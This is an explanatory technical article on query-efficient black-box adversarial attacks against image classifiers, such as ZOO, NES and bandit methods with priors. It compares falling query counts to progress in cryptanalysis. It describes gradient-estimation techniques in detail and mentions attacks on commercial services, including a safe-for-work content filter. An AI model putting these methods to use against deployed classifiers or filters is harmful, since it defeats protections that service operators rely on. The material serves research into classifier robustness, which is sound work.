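# The falling number of queries needed for black-box adversarial examples, compared with progress in cryptanalysis

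## Query counts and key strengths

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "ambulance", usually with a score for every possible label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set bound, so that the classifier gets it wrong. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can compute the change directly, but one who can only send pictures and read the answers, like a customer of an online recognition service, has to find it by trial and error. Each trial is called a query and consists of sending one input and reading one output.

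Researchers rate these black-box attacks largely by how many queries they need per image, and that number has fallen sharply. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) reports that ZOO, a 2017 method that probes the classifier pixel by pixel, needs about half a million queries for a moderate-sized image. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needed 197 on average against a standard network, though the two figures come from different set-ups. Cryptographers have seen similar declines for much longer. They state a cipher's strength as the amount of work the best known attack requires, and that amount also drops from time to time.

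### What counts as an adversarial example

The definition that Andriushchenko and colleagues use is the common one. A classifier is a function f that takes an image x, written as d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns K scores, one per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Suppose that answer is the correct class y. Then x′ is an adversarial example for x if

argmaxₖ fₖ(x′) ≠ y, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and every number in x′ lies between 0 and 1.

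These conditions mean that the top class is now a wrong one, the change is no larger than ε, and the result is still an image. The number ε is the perturbation bound, and the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research, a typical maximum-norm bound is 0.05, or about 13 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Much smaller changes can also work. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that earlier researchers had found ImageNet examples that were indistinguishable by eye from the originals.

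A toy example shows how such small changes can alter a classifier's output. The classifier multiplies each pixel of a 10,000-pixel grey image by a weight, either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and outputs "cat" when the total is above zero. A picture of a cat gets a total of 3. An attacker then lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.05 (assuming no pixel is too close to black or white to change by that much). Each pixel's change reduces the total by 0.0005, so 10,000 of them reduce it by 5, to −2, and the classifier no longer outputs "cat". The change measures 0.05 in the maximum norm and 0.05 × √10,000 = 5 in the Euclidean norm.

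If the attacker had instead chosen at random whether to raise or lower each pixel, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, typically moving the total by about 0.05. So the attacker needs to learn the 10,000 signs, or enough of them. Real networks are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but the problem is much the same.

### What the attacker gets to see

How hard it is to learn the signs depends on the attacker's access. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can read the signs from them without any queries. In the score-based setting, the attacker sees the total (in a real classifier, the class scores or probabilities). The attacker can learn one sign by nudging one pixel and checking whether the total rises or falls, so the naive attack on the toy classifier takes 10,001 queries, including one for the original picture. In the label-only setting,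 the attacker sees only the word "cat". Nearly every nudged picture still returns "cat", so the attacker learns nothing from changing a single pixel until the picture is very close to the point where the label changes.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how success rates and query counts change when the attacker sees less of the classifier's output. They attacked Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, with a maximum-norm bound of 0.05. When the attacker saw all the class probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker saw only the top class and its probability, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With only the top label, the attack took about 2.7 million queries and succeeded on 90%. The restricted settings are realistic.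 At the time, Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for only some of the top classes, and Google Photos showed labels without scores.

Those attacks were targeted, meaning that the attacker wants one particular wrong class. Untargeted attacks are easier because any wrong class counts as success. Moon and colleagues, again using Inception v3 and a perturbation limit of 0.05, found that the same method averaged 722 queries for untargeted attacks and 7,485 for targeted ones.

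Attackers also differ in their query budgets and in the resources they start with. The query budget is the largest number of queries allowed for one adversarial example, and in practice a time limit or a price per query may set it. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023) classifies attacks by the feedback, query access and auxiliary data available to the attacker. An attacker with a surrogate, a model of their own that behaves like the target, can do much of the work on it instead of querying the target. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the resulting saving in queries doesn't account for the computation used to train the surrogate.

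### How papers report a count

A typical experiment starts with about a thousand images that the classifier labels correctly. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that including images it already gets wrong would inflate the success rate. The attack runs on each image until it succeeds or reaches a query limit, usually 10,000 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. The failure rate is the share of images on which the attack fails. For the remaining images, the paper reports the average number of queries, which a few difficult images can raise considerably, and usually the median, the number of queries within which half of the successful attacks finish.

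The trouble is in "the remaining images". An attack that gives up on every difficult image keeps only its cheap successes, and its average looks good for exactly that reason. A stronger attack also cracks some difficult images just under the cap, and those raise its average. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran into this when they compared their Square Attack with SimBA-DCT, one of the attacks from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, on Inception v3 with a Euclidean bound of 5 and a cap of 10,000:

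| | SimBA-DCT | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| Average queries, successes only | 651 | 1,100 |
| Median queries, successes only | 564 | 385 |
| Average queries, images that every compared attack solved | 647 | 352 |
| Average queries, each failure counted as 10,000 | about 3,970 | about 1,730 |

SimBA-DCT uses about 40% fewer queries by the usual average, but the Square Attack does better in every other row. The last row is calculated from the first two, using a convention from the supplement to *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) that counts each failed image as using the maximum number of queries.

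Medians can mislead even more when they leave out failed attacks, because they make a network look easier to attack than it is. Moon and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust, with a cap of 20,000 queries per image. Their attack was the best of the black-box methods compared, with a median of 356 queries when it succeeded, but it failed on 52% of the images. Counting each failure as 20,000 queries raises the median to 20,000, because more than half of the images reached the cap.

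An average over the images that all attacks solved leaves out the hard images, and it changes with whichever weak attack is in the comparison. An average that includes failures depends on the query cap, which varies between papers. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) uses a cap of 2,000 on the ground that 10,000 is unrealistically many. It also plots the success rate against the number of queries, which is probably the best option because readers can then apply any budget. *Back in Black* (2021) found that papers also differ in the constraints an attack must meet to count as a success, including whether it has to finish within a fixed budget.

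Query counts also depend heavily on the perturbation bound. When Moon and colleagues tightened the bound on ImageNet from 0.05 to 0.01, using the same attack and network, the average number of queries rose from 722 to 2,141 and the failure rate rose from 1.5% to 18.7%.

### What the strength of a cipher measures

A cipher uses a secret key to turn readable text (plaintext) into ciphertext. In principle, anyone can break it by brute force, trying every key. An n-bit key requires up to 2^n trials, so each extra bit doubles the work. *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2013), describes every cleverer attack as a shortcut that in effect shortens the key. For example, the old American standard DES has a 56-bit key, and an attack that takes 2^39 operations in effect shortens it by 17 bits, to 39.

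NIST, the US standards institute, defines *security strength* the same way in its glossary. A system has a strength of N bits if breaking it takes 2^N operations. The strength can be well below the length of the key. Triple DES with three separate 56-bit keys uses 168 key bits, but a 2025 draft of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* rates its strength at 112 bits. The draft also says that advances in cryptanalysis and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on describing different types of algorithm by a single number.

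A single number is an awkward measure of an attack, partly because attacks require both computation and data. Time complexity counts the operations, usually trial encryptions, that attackers carry out on their own machines. Data complexity counts the pairs of plaintext and matching ciphertext that they must first obtain under the key they are trying to find. The DES attack that Schneier mentions needs 70 terabytes of known plaintext. DES works on 8-byte blocks, so that is nearly nine trillion blocks, or about 2^43. This data requirement is larger than the attack's time complexity, and Schneier calls it impractical. For AES-128, the present standard with a 128-bit key, *Cipher security summary*, an online table of published attacks, lists a best attack with a time of 2^126.1 and data of 2^88.

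A query count is more like data complexity than like a measure of computation. Both count interactions with a target that holds something the attacker lacks, either the key or the model's parameters. The defender can therefore limit both, but can't limit the computation an attacker does on their own machines. A service can cap each customer's queries, and NIST recommends limiting how much information any one key protects.

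Black-box attacks on classifiers most resemble chosen-plaintext attacks, where the attacker picks the inputs. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir have the target encrypt pairs of related plaintexts under the same key and study how the differences develop. Changing a pixel slightly and watching the classifier's score is similar. But a successful attack of this kind on a cipher reveals the key, and therefore everything the key protects, while a few hundred queries to a classifier produce one altered picture.

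### Attacks always get better

A query count and a strength in bits both describe the best attack known on some date. Nobody has proved that AES-128 has no attack faster than the best one known, and an experiment in which a classifier withstands 10,000 queries shows only that the attacks tested failed. How useful is such a claim after attacks improve, and could its author have allowed for the improvement in advance?

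*Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols* (Hoffman and Schneier, 2005) quotes an old saying from inside the US National Security Agency: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." For a fixed target, this is almost a matter of logic. Old attacks still work after new ones are published, so the least work known to break the target can fall but not rise. We can't infer from the saying how fast that amount falls or where it stops.

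In his 2015 post *SHA-1 Freestart Collision*, Schneier gives three reasons for the trend. Computers get faster, which speeds up every attack. Researchers keep adjusting existing attacks, and now and then they invent new ones. Schneier calls the first generally predictable, the second somewhat predictable and the third "not at all predictable".

Faster hardware, the predictable part of progress, does little to reduce query counts. It lets an attacker finish 2^60 operations sooner, but a given method still needs the same number of queries to the target model. Faster hardware does help indirectly, by making surrogate models faster to train. Query counts therefore fall mainly when researchers refine existing methods or invent new ones. Anyone who states robustness as a number of queries is relying on a forecast of this progress, which is the hardest kind to predict.

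People who accept the proverb still disagree about what to do. In 2005, researchers had just found weaknesses in MD5 and SHA-1, two widely used functions that condense a message into a short fingerprint. Schneier wanted everyone to start moving to the longer SHA-256 at once to widen the security margin, the distance between the best known attack and one that would break the system in use. His co-author Hoffman thought this might be unwise because the attacks had shown no discernible effect in the real world and it was not yet clear which replacement would last. They agreed that every protocol should be able to change its algorithms.

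In 2013 Schneier put the practical limit of brute force somewhere under 80 bits, so an attack on a 128-bit cipher would have to remove at least 48 bits of security before it mattered in practice. Image classifiers never had a comparable margin. An attack with a million queries, about 2^20, would have cost $2,400 at the 2018 prices that Ilyas and colleagues quote for one commercial service.

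## Estimating gradients from queries

The signs in the toy example are part of a larger object, the gradient. For an image of d numbers, the gradient is a list of d slopes. Each slope gᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when the i-th number changes a little and the others stay fixed. The toy classifier's gradient is its list of weights, the same for every picture. A real network has a different gradient at every image, but close to a given image x its score F still behaves much like a weighted sum:

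F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Under a maximum-norm bound of ε, this sum falls the most when every number moves by ε against the sign of its slope. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this change as a one-step white-box attack. The approximation gets worse further from x, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. An attacker without the model's parameters has to estimate the slopes from queries.

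### Two queries per slope

The usual measurement is the symmetric difference. The attacker raises one number by a small amount h and queries, lowers it by h and queries again, and divides the difference between the scores by 2h:

gᵢ ≈ [F(x + heᵢ) − F(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Querying on both sides cancels most of the error from curvature. For example, F(t) = t³ has a true slope of 3 at t = 1. With h = 0.1, a one-sided measurement gives (1.331 − 1)/0.1 = 3.31, while the symmetric one gives (1.331 − 0.729)/0.2 = 3.01. The symmetric error shrinks with the square of h, so a step ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller.

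There is a limit to how small h can usefully be, because the two scores eventually differ only in their last decimals. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used h = 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is at most about a fortieth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. A service that accepts only such files would usually round the change away. The attack therefore needs a target that accepts unrounded pixel values and returns precise scores. The precision of the scores matters a lot, as *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues) showed by rounding the class probabilities to two decimals. With the attack settings unchanged, even the strongest attacks succeeded at most 28.0% of the time.

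A full gradient takes 2d queries, which grows quickly with the size of the image:

| Images | Numbers per image | Queries for one full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28 × 28 = 784 | 1,568 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 6,144 |
| ImageNet, as Inception v3 takes them | 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 | 536,406 |

An attacker can make this many queries when the images are small. Bhagoji and colleagues estimated the full gradient at each of ten steps on CIFAR-10, using 61,440 queries per image. They got two networks to output a chosen wrong class on all 1,000 images, the same success rate as a white-box attacker using the true gradient. An attacker who sees precise scores can therefore do about as much damage as one who sees the parameters, but needs many queries to do it. Ten steps against Inception v3, which takes larger images, would require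 5.4 million queries per image.

### ZOO

Chen and colleagues made the method work on Inception v3 by never measuring a whole gradient. Their attack, ZOO (for "zeroth order optimization", which means optimising with function values alone), starts from a quantity for the attacker to minimise:

‖x − x₀‖² + c · max(largest log-probability of any other class − log-probability of the target class, 0)

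The first term is the squared Euclidean size of the change from the original image x₀. The second falls to zero once the target class has the highest score, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. ZOO therefore has no fixed perturbation bound, but searches for a small change and keeps shrinking it after the first success. For untargeted attacks, the second term compares the original class with the highest-scoring other class.

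The attack uses logarithms because a well-trained network gives nearly all the probability to one class. In one experiment, Inception v3 gave a picture of a bagel 97.0% for "bagel" and 0.0006% for "grand piano", the class the attackers wanted. A small change to the image that doubles the piano's probability adds only 0.0006 percentage points. In natural logarithms, the gap between the two classes starts at about 12, and the same change reduces it by about 0.69.

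In each iteration, the attack picks 128 numbers at random, measures the slope of each with two queries, and updates them immediately, so an iteration takes 256 queries instead of 536,406. Adam, a standard rule that uses running averages of a number's past slopes, sets the size of each update. One more query, at the unchanged image, would also give the curvature in all 128 directions. Chen and colleagues tried using the curvature to choose the steps, but Adam was usually faster and changed the image less.

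Even at 256 queries per iteration, working through 268,203 numbers is slow. ZOO has three ways to avoid most of them:

- **A smaller search space.** The attacker optimises a coarse 32 × 32 × 3 pattern and stretches it smoothly to the full size of the image. That leaves 3,072 numbers, 87 times fewer, and each one shifts a patch roughly nine pixels wide.
- **Hierarchical search.** A coarse pattern may be unable to fool the network at all. When progress stalls, the attacker moves to a 64 × 64 × 3 pattern and later to 128 × 128 × 3, carrying over the changes found so far.
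- **Importance sampling.** In the larger spaces, the attacker picks numbers more often from regions where the pattern has already changed a lot, which tend to lie near the main object.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studied how much larger adversarial changes must be when an attacker can only combine m randomly chosen directions out of d. If the boundary between the classes is fairly flat, the smallest adversarial change available to the attacker is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one overall. With 3,072 directions out of 268,203, that factor is 9.3. ZOO's changes were on average only 3.2 times as long as those of a white-box attack (1.199 against 0.373). That average leaves out the images on which ZOO failed, which would probably have needed longer changes, but smooth patterns still seem to suit an attacker better than random directions.

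### What ZOO's query counts mean

The untargeted test used 150 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. Chen and colleagues used the 32 × 32 × 3 space throughout and stopped each attack at 1,500 iterations, which took about 20 minutes. With 128 slope measurements per iteration, each attack could make up to 192,000 measurements, or about 384,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 88.9% of the images.

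The figure of 384,000 is a maximum, not an average. Chen and colleagues did not report how many queries a typical image needed before its first success, and some of the queries went toward shrinking changes that already worked. Other researchers have since given their own figures for the number of queries ZOO uses, including the half a million quoted by Moon and colleagues.

The targeted result on Inception v3 comes from a single image, the bagel. Chen and colleagues picked it because the untargeted attack had failed on it, and they chose "grand piano" as the target class to make the task even harder. They ran 20,000 iterations over about 260 minutes, moving to the larger patterns at iterations 2,000 and 10,000. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without importance sampling, it took until iteration 17,403, more than half a million queries later,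 and without the hierarchical search it never succeeded. The result shows that ZOO could succeed at a very hard targeted attack, but one image chosen for its difficulty is little evidence of how many queries such attacks usually need.

### Random directions instead of single pixels

Ilyas and colleagues took a different approach to the same problem. They used natural evolution strategies (NES), an existing optimisation method that changes every pixel in every query. It replaces the score F(x) with the average score over a cloud of noisy copies of the image:

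J(x) = average of F(x + σu)

Here u is a vector of d independent samples from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the noise. When σ is small, J is nearly equal to F and their gradients are nearly equal too, but the gradient of J has a convenient form.

To see why, write θ for a noisy copy and p(θ) for its probability density, which is proportional to exp(−‖θ − x‖²/2σ²). Then J(x) is the integral of F(θ)p(θ). Moving x changes only p, and the gradient of p with respect to x is p(θ)(θ − x)/σ². Since θ − x = σu, this gives

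gradient of J = average of F(x + σu) · u/σ

The attacker can estimate the right-hand side without access to the inside of the network. They draw random directions, query the network on the noisy images, multiply each direction by the score it got, and average the results.

In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. Each term contains F(x) · u/σ, which averages out to zero in the long run but is enormous for any single u. With σ = 0.001 and a score of 0.5, it is 500 times u. NES therefore uses directions in opposite pairs, u and −u, so that this part cancels:

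estimated gradient = average over pairs of [F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)]/2σ · u

The fraction is again the symmetric difference, but along a random direction u instead of a single pixel. It measures g·u, the sum of all the slopes weighted by the entries of u. Multiplying this number by u gives a vector with one entry per pixel. A single pair of queries gives a poor estimate of the gradient, but the errors have no preferred direction, so the average over many pairs approaches g.

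The attacker then takes a projected gradient step. It moves every pixel value by a fixed amount η in the direction given by the sign of its estimated gradient, then resets any value outside the range x₀ ± ε to the nearest edge of that range. The attack also uses momentum, carrying part of each earlier estimate over into the next step.

### One step with four pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels, its score for the target class is 0.5, and the true slopes, which the attacker doesn't know, are (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1). Measuring the slopes one at a time would take eight queries. The attacker instead uses two random pairs with σ = 0.001, which takes four queries.

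| Random direction u | Score at x + σu | Score at x − σu | Slope along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, −0.4, 0.5, 0.9) | 0.50085 | 0.49915 | 0.85 |
| (−0.5, 1.1, 0.4, −0.8) | 0.49953 | 0.50047 | −0.47 |

Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives an estimate of about (0.63, −0.43, 0.12, 0.57). The last entry is far off and has the wrong sign, but the other three signs are right. To raise the target's score, the attacker follows the estimated signs and moves the four pixels up, down, up and up by 0.01 each. The score rises by 0.01 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1) = 0.010. With all four signs right it would have risen by 0.012, so half the queries gave five sixths of the gain. Other random draws would do better or worse.

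### The NES test on 1,000 images

Ilyas and colleagues used NES to get the 99.2% success rate and the median of 11,550 queries on Inception v3 at a bound of 0.05. They attacked 1,000 random ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target class, using 50 queries (25 pairs) per gradient estimate, steps of 0.01, and a limit of one million queries. The median attack therefore took 231 steps, which together used about 2% of the queries needed to measure one full gradient.

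*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same paper, reported the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries, more than twice the median.

The 2018 paper describes NES as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. Dividing 3.9 million by 11,550 gives about 340, but that compares ZOO's query count on one deliberately hard image with NES's median over 1,000 random ones. NES was also allowed to change each of an image's 268,203 numbers by up to 0.05, a Euclidean change of up to about 26, whereas ZOO's change to the bagel measured 3.4. And NES stops at its first success, while ZOO goes on to shrink the change. Ilyas and colleagues did not compare the two attacks directly, because they measure change in different norms and ZOO runs on a fixed budget. NES clearly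 needs far fewer queries to find an adversarial example within a typical bound, but how many times fewer is uncertain.

### Why a rough gradient is enough

An attack can succeed with 2% of the queries needed for one gradient because a rough estimate of the gradient is enough. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) computed the true gradient for 1,000 ImageNet images, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the components and set the other signs by coin flip. Half of the coin flips are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. A single step of 0.05 along these signs still fooled the network on more than 60% of the images.

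Getting the signs right matters most for the largest slopes. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) repeated the experiment on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. With correct signs for only the 30% of numbers that had the largest slopes, the networks misclassified about 70% of the images in each dataset.

The toy classifier shows where this tolerance comes from. The cat picture had a total of 3, and moving all 10,000 pixels the right way lowered it by 5. Each wrong sign cancels one right sign, so the attacker needs a little over 8,000 correct signs, or 80%. If the picture instead had 268,203 pixels, with weights of the same size and the same total of 3, the largest possible change would be 134, and the attacker would need only a little over 51% of the signs. Measuring the full gradient takes more queries when there are more pixels,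 but the attacker may also need less of it. Real networks may not keep the same sensitivity per pixel as images grow, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

NES estimates are very rough. Their accuracy is usually measured by the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *QEBA* (2020), which analyses a label-only attack, puts it at about 0.02 for 100 random directions on a 224 × 224 colour image. For score-based estimates it is roughly √(k/d), where k is the number of directions and d is the number of dimensions. With 25 directions and 268,203 dimensions, it is about 0.01.

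A step along such an estimate makes about 1% as much progress as an equally long step along the true gradient, but it takes only about 0.01% as many queries (50 instead of 536,406). Progress also adds up over many steps, while the errors largely cancel. If the gradient stayed the same throughout a median attack and the attacker pooled all 5,775 directions, the estimate's similarity to the true gradient would reach about 0.15. That corresponds to roughly 55% correct signs, close to the 60% in the one-step experiment.

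The same arithmetic explains why measuring random directions can work better than measuring single pixels. If the slopes are all of similar size and an attacker measures 5,775 of them individually, moving those pixels as far as a maximum-norm bound allows achieves about 2% (5,775/268,203) of the largest possible effect. Measuring the same number of random directions achieves about 15%, because the attacker can then move every pixel, and slightly more than half move the right way.

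This advantage disappears under a Euclidean bound, because the attacker can concentrate the whole allowed change on the pixels they have measured. ZOO penalises Euclidean change, so the switch to random directions probably explains only part of the gap between ZOO and NES.

### How the cost depends on image size

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, conclude that random directions offer no advantage in standard optimisation. They calculated that matching the accuracy of measuring every slope separately takes at least d random directions, where d is the number of dimensions, and that the number needed grows in proportion to d. An attacker can use just two queries per step, but theory then requires steps d times smaller, so the total number of queries does not fall.

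This is consistent with the attack results because the goals differ. Berahas and colleagues want estimates accurate enough to guarantee steady progress towards a minimum, while an attacker can stop as soon as the label changes, usually long before reaching a minimum. NES would need at least as many queries as ZOO to measure the full gradient, but it can succeed without most of that information.

If that is right, the randomness itself shouldn't matter much, and the evidence mostly supports this. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) found the choice of random distribution largely unimportant. Bhagoji and colleagues saved queries without Gaussian noise by dividing the pixel values into random groups of eight and measuring one slope per group. With ten steps of 768 queries on CIFAR-10, this untargeted attack succeeded on 99.0% of images. An attack along random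 directions, which they treat as equivalent to NES, succeeded on 88.0% with the same 7,680 queries. They also found the random-direction attack more sensitive to step sizes, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

The grouping method succeeded against a real content filter from the company Clarifai on 95.2% of a small sample of 21 images, using about 200 queries per image. The filter decides whether a picture is safe for work, so each image has only one possible wrong answer, and the query count isn't comparable to that of a targeted attack on a classifier with 1,000 classes.

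The best direct evidence on image size comes from the 2017 version of the NES paper. With the same bound of 0.05, the targeted attack averaged 4,910 queries on CIFAR-10 and 24,780 on ImageNet. The ImageNet inputs have 87 times as many numbers, but the attack needed only five times as many queries. The two networks also differ in other ways, such as having ten classes for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet, so this comparison can't establish a general rule. But it does rule out a query count that rises in proportion to the number of pixels, as it does for full finite differences.

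An attack can need many queries even if the number per step doesn't depend on image size. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attack a model that reads document pages and returns only text. They score each answer by its similarity to the original transcription, then estimate a gradient from q random pairs of queries, so each estimate takes 2q queries at any resolution. None of the nine untargeted attacks completed in their pilot reached the success threshold.

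Random-direction estimates remain in wide use. *AutoZOOM* (2018) uses them in place of ZOO's pixel-by-pixel measurements. It averages over several directions only after its first successful attack, to improve the image. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, still call gradient estimation the most prominent approach to score-based attacks. Their defence alters the returned probabilities so that the estimates point the wrong way, without changing the top label.

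Researchers are also still improving the estimators. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) reports an attack on an MNIST network that needs about a third as many iterations as one using a plain estimator, and fewer still when it reuses query results from earlier iterations. But Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES is already close to optimal for an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the gradient, so such an attacker can improve the estimate itself only a little.

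## Optimality proofs and the use of prior knowledge

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues prove that NES is nearly optimal and present an attack that beats it. Both are possible because knowing that the input is a photograph reveals something about its gradient, and the proof doesn't account for this knowledge. Cryptographers had found the same kind of gap between proof and attack decades earlier, in the discrete logarithm problem.

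### Gradient estimation as a system of equations

Each pair of NES queries gives the slope u·g along one direction u. After k pairs the attacker therefore has k linear equations for the d entries of the unknown gradient g:

Ag = y

Row i of the matrix A is the i-th direction, and yᵢ is the slope along it. For Inception v3, the gradient has d = 268,203 entries, but the attacker typically measures only k = 25 or 50 slopes per step, so infinitely many gradients fit the measurements. Ilyas and colleagues define the attacker's task as picking the unit vector whose inner product with the true gradient is largest on average.

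Least squares, the textbook method for such systems, picks the shortest vector that satisfies every equation. Apart from a constant factor, its formula differs from that of NES in one place:

least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

NES: Aᵀy

Both estimates are weighted sums of the directions. NES uses the measured slopes as weights, while least squares first corrects them for overlap between the directions, so that it doesn't count the same information twice. The overlaps are the entries of AAᵀ. If all the directions had length 1 and were at right angles, AAᵀ would be the identity matrix and the two estimates would be equal. Random directions in 268,203 dimensions come very close to meeting these conditions.

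NES and least squares can give similar results even when the random directions overlap strongly. In the four-pixel example of the previous section, the two directions are far from perpendicular. NES gave an estimate of about (0.63, −0.43, 0.12, 0.57), and least squares gives (0.39, −0.11, 0.17, 0.28). The two estimates have the same signs, including the wrong sign for the last pixel, and the cosine similarity to the true gradient rises only from 0.70 with NES to 0.74 with least squares.

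The theorem in *Prior Convictions* puts a limit on the difference. If the directions have an average squared length of 1, then with probability at least 1 − p,

⟨least squares, g⟩ − ⟨NES, g⟩ ≤ O(√((k/d) · log³(k/p))) · ‖g‖²

The right-hand side becomes small when d is much larger than k. When the measurement errors are Gaussian and equally large in every direction, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than least squares. When there are far fewer measurements than unknowns, least squares has the lowest variance of all estimators that fit the measurements exactly. If NES is nearly as good as least squares, it is therefore nearly the best available estimator in these cases.

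The theorem's bound is very loose at realistic sizes. For k = 100 and d = 300,000, Ilyas and colleagues calculate a right-hand side of 1.25‖g‖², but the left-hand side can never exceed ‖g‖², so the bound adds no information at that size. The theorem's conclusion still looks right, because an intermediate step of the proof bounds the left-hand side by the norm of (AAᵀ)⁻¹ − I multiplied by the inner product that NES achieves. Standard estimates for random matrices put that norm at about 0.04, so NES comes within about 4% of least squares.

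### The assumption that fails

The k measurements determine the part of the gradient along the k directions and give no information about the rest. If all gradients are equally likely beforehand, the best guess for the rest is zero, which is what least squares returns. An attacker can improve on this only with a prior, which is advance knowledge that some kinds of gradient are more likely than others.

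Compressed sensing was an obvious candidate, but it didn't work. It reconstructs a long vector from few measurements, and depends on the vector being sparse, or mostly zeros, in some representation. Ilyas and colleagues looked at the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images as raw pixels, as wavelets and in a basis fitted to the data, and found that they weren't sparse in any of the three.

Two other regularities did turn up. The first is that the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Along the path of an NES attack, the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, averaged over 1,000 images. They stayed correlated even when a single step was as long as the whole change that a typical Euclidean bound allows. NES, with a similarity of about 0.01 for a fresh estimate, was discarding information that had hardly gone out of date. (The original NES attack did keep some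 of it, in the form of momentum.)

The second regularity is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, just as they tend to have similar colours. To measure this, Ilyas and colleagues divided each gradient into square tiles and replaced every slope with the average over its tile. The blurred gradients remained fairly similar to the originals, even with large tiles. An attacker can therefore estimate one number per tile and colour channel. Tiles of 6 × 6 pixels reduce the number of unknowns from 268,203 to about 7,500.

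The benefit of tiling depends on the similarity c between the blurred gradient and the true one. With k random directions, an ordinary estimate has a similarity of about √(k/d) to the true gradient, and a tiled one has about c√(36k/d), which is 6c times as high. Tiling therefore helps whenever c is above 1/6. For a completely random gradient, c would be about 1/6 and there would be no gain, as the optimality result requires. ZOO's coarse 32 × 32 pattern exploited the same regularity a year earlier, though Chen and colleagues used the pattern to shrink the search and did not treat it as knowledge about the gradient.

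### Carrying an estimate forward

To use both priors, Ilyas and colleagues turned to bandit optimisation, a framework in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only what that action cost. Here the action is a guess at the gradient, and the cost falls as the guess lines up better with the true gradient. The attacker stores the current guess in a vector v and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two variants of the guess, v + δu and v − δu.
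2. Query the classifier on the image shifted slightly along each variant.
3. Compare the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, on the two shifted images. Adjust v towards u if the first has the higher loss and away from u if the second does, in proportion to the difference.
4. Move the image a short way along v, staying within the perturbation bound, and start again with the same v.

Each round takes two queries, after which the image changes. In the same experiments, NES spent 100 queries on each estimate under the maximum-norm bound, then started the next from scratch. The method saves queries by keeping old measurements, as its individual measurements are no better than those of NES. If the loss were exactly a weighted sum of the pixels, v would cancel out of the comparison in step 3 and leave the slope along u, which NES also measures.

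For the maximum norm, each entry of v stays between −1 and 1 and acts like a degree of confidence in the sign of one slope. An entry starts at 0. A measurement of strength 0.5 in favour of a positive slope moves it to 0.46, a second moves it to 0.76, and an equally strong measurement in favour of a negative slope returns it to 0.46. For the tiling prior, the attacker stores v at the coarse resolution and enlarges it before using it to change the image.

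The main test was an untargeted attack on Inception v3, with 10,000 random ImageNet images and a cap of 10,000 queries:

| | NES | Bandit, time prior only | Bandit, both priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum norm** | | | |
| Average queries, successes only | 1,735 | 1,781 | 1,117 |
| Failure rate | 22.2% | 11.6% | 4.6% |
| Average queries, images that NES solved | 1,735 | 1,214 | 703 |
| **Euclidean norm** | | | |
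| Average queries, successes only | 2,938 | 2,690 | 1,858 |
| Failure rate | 34.4% | 30.4% | 15.5% |
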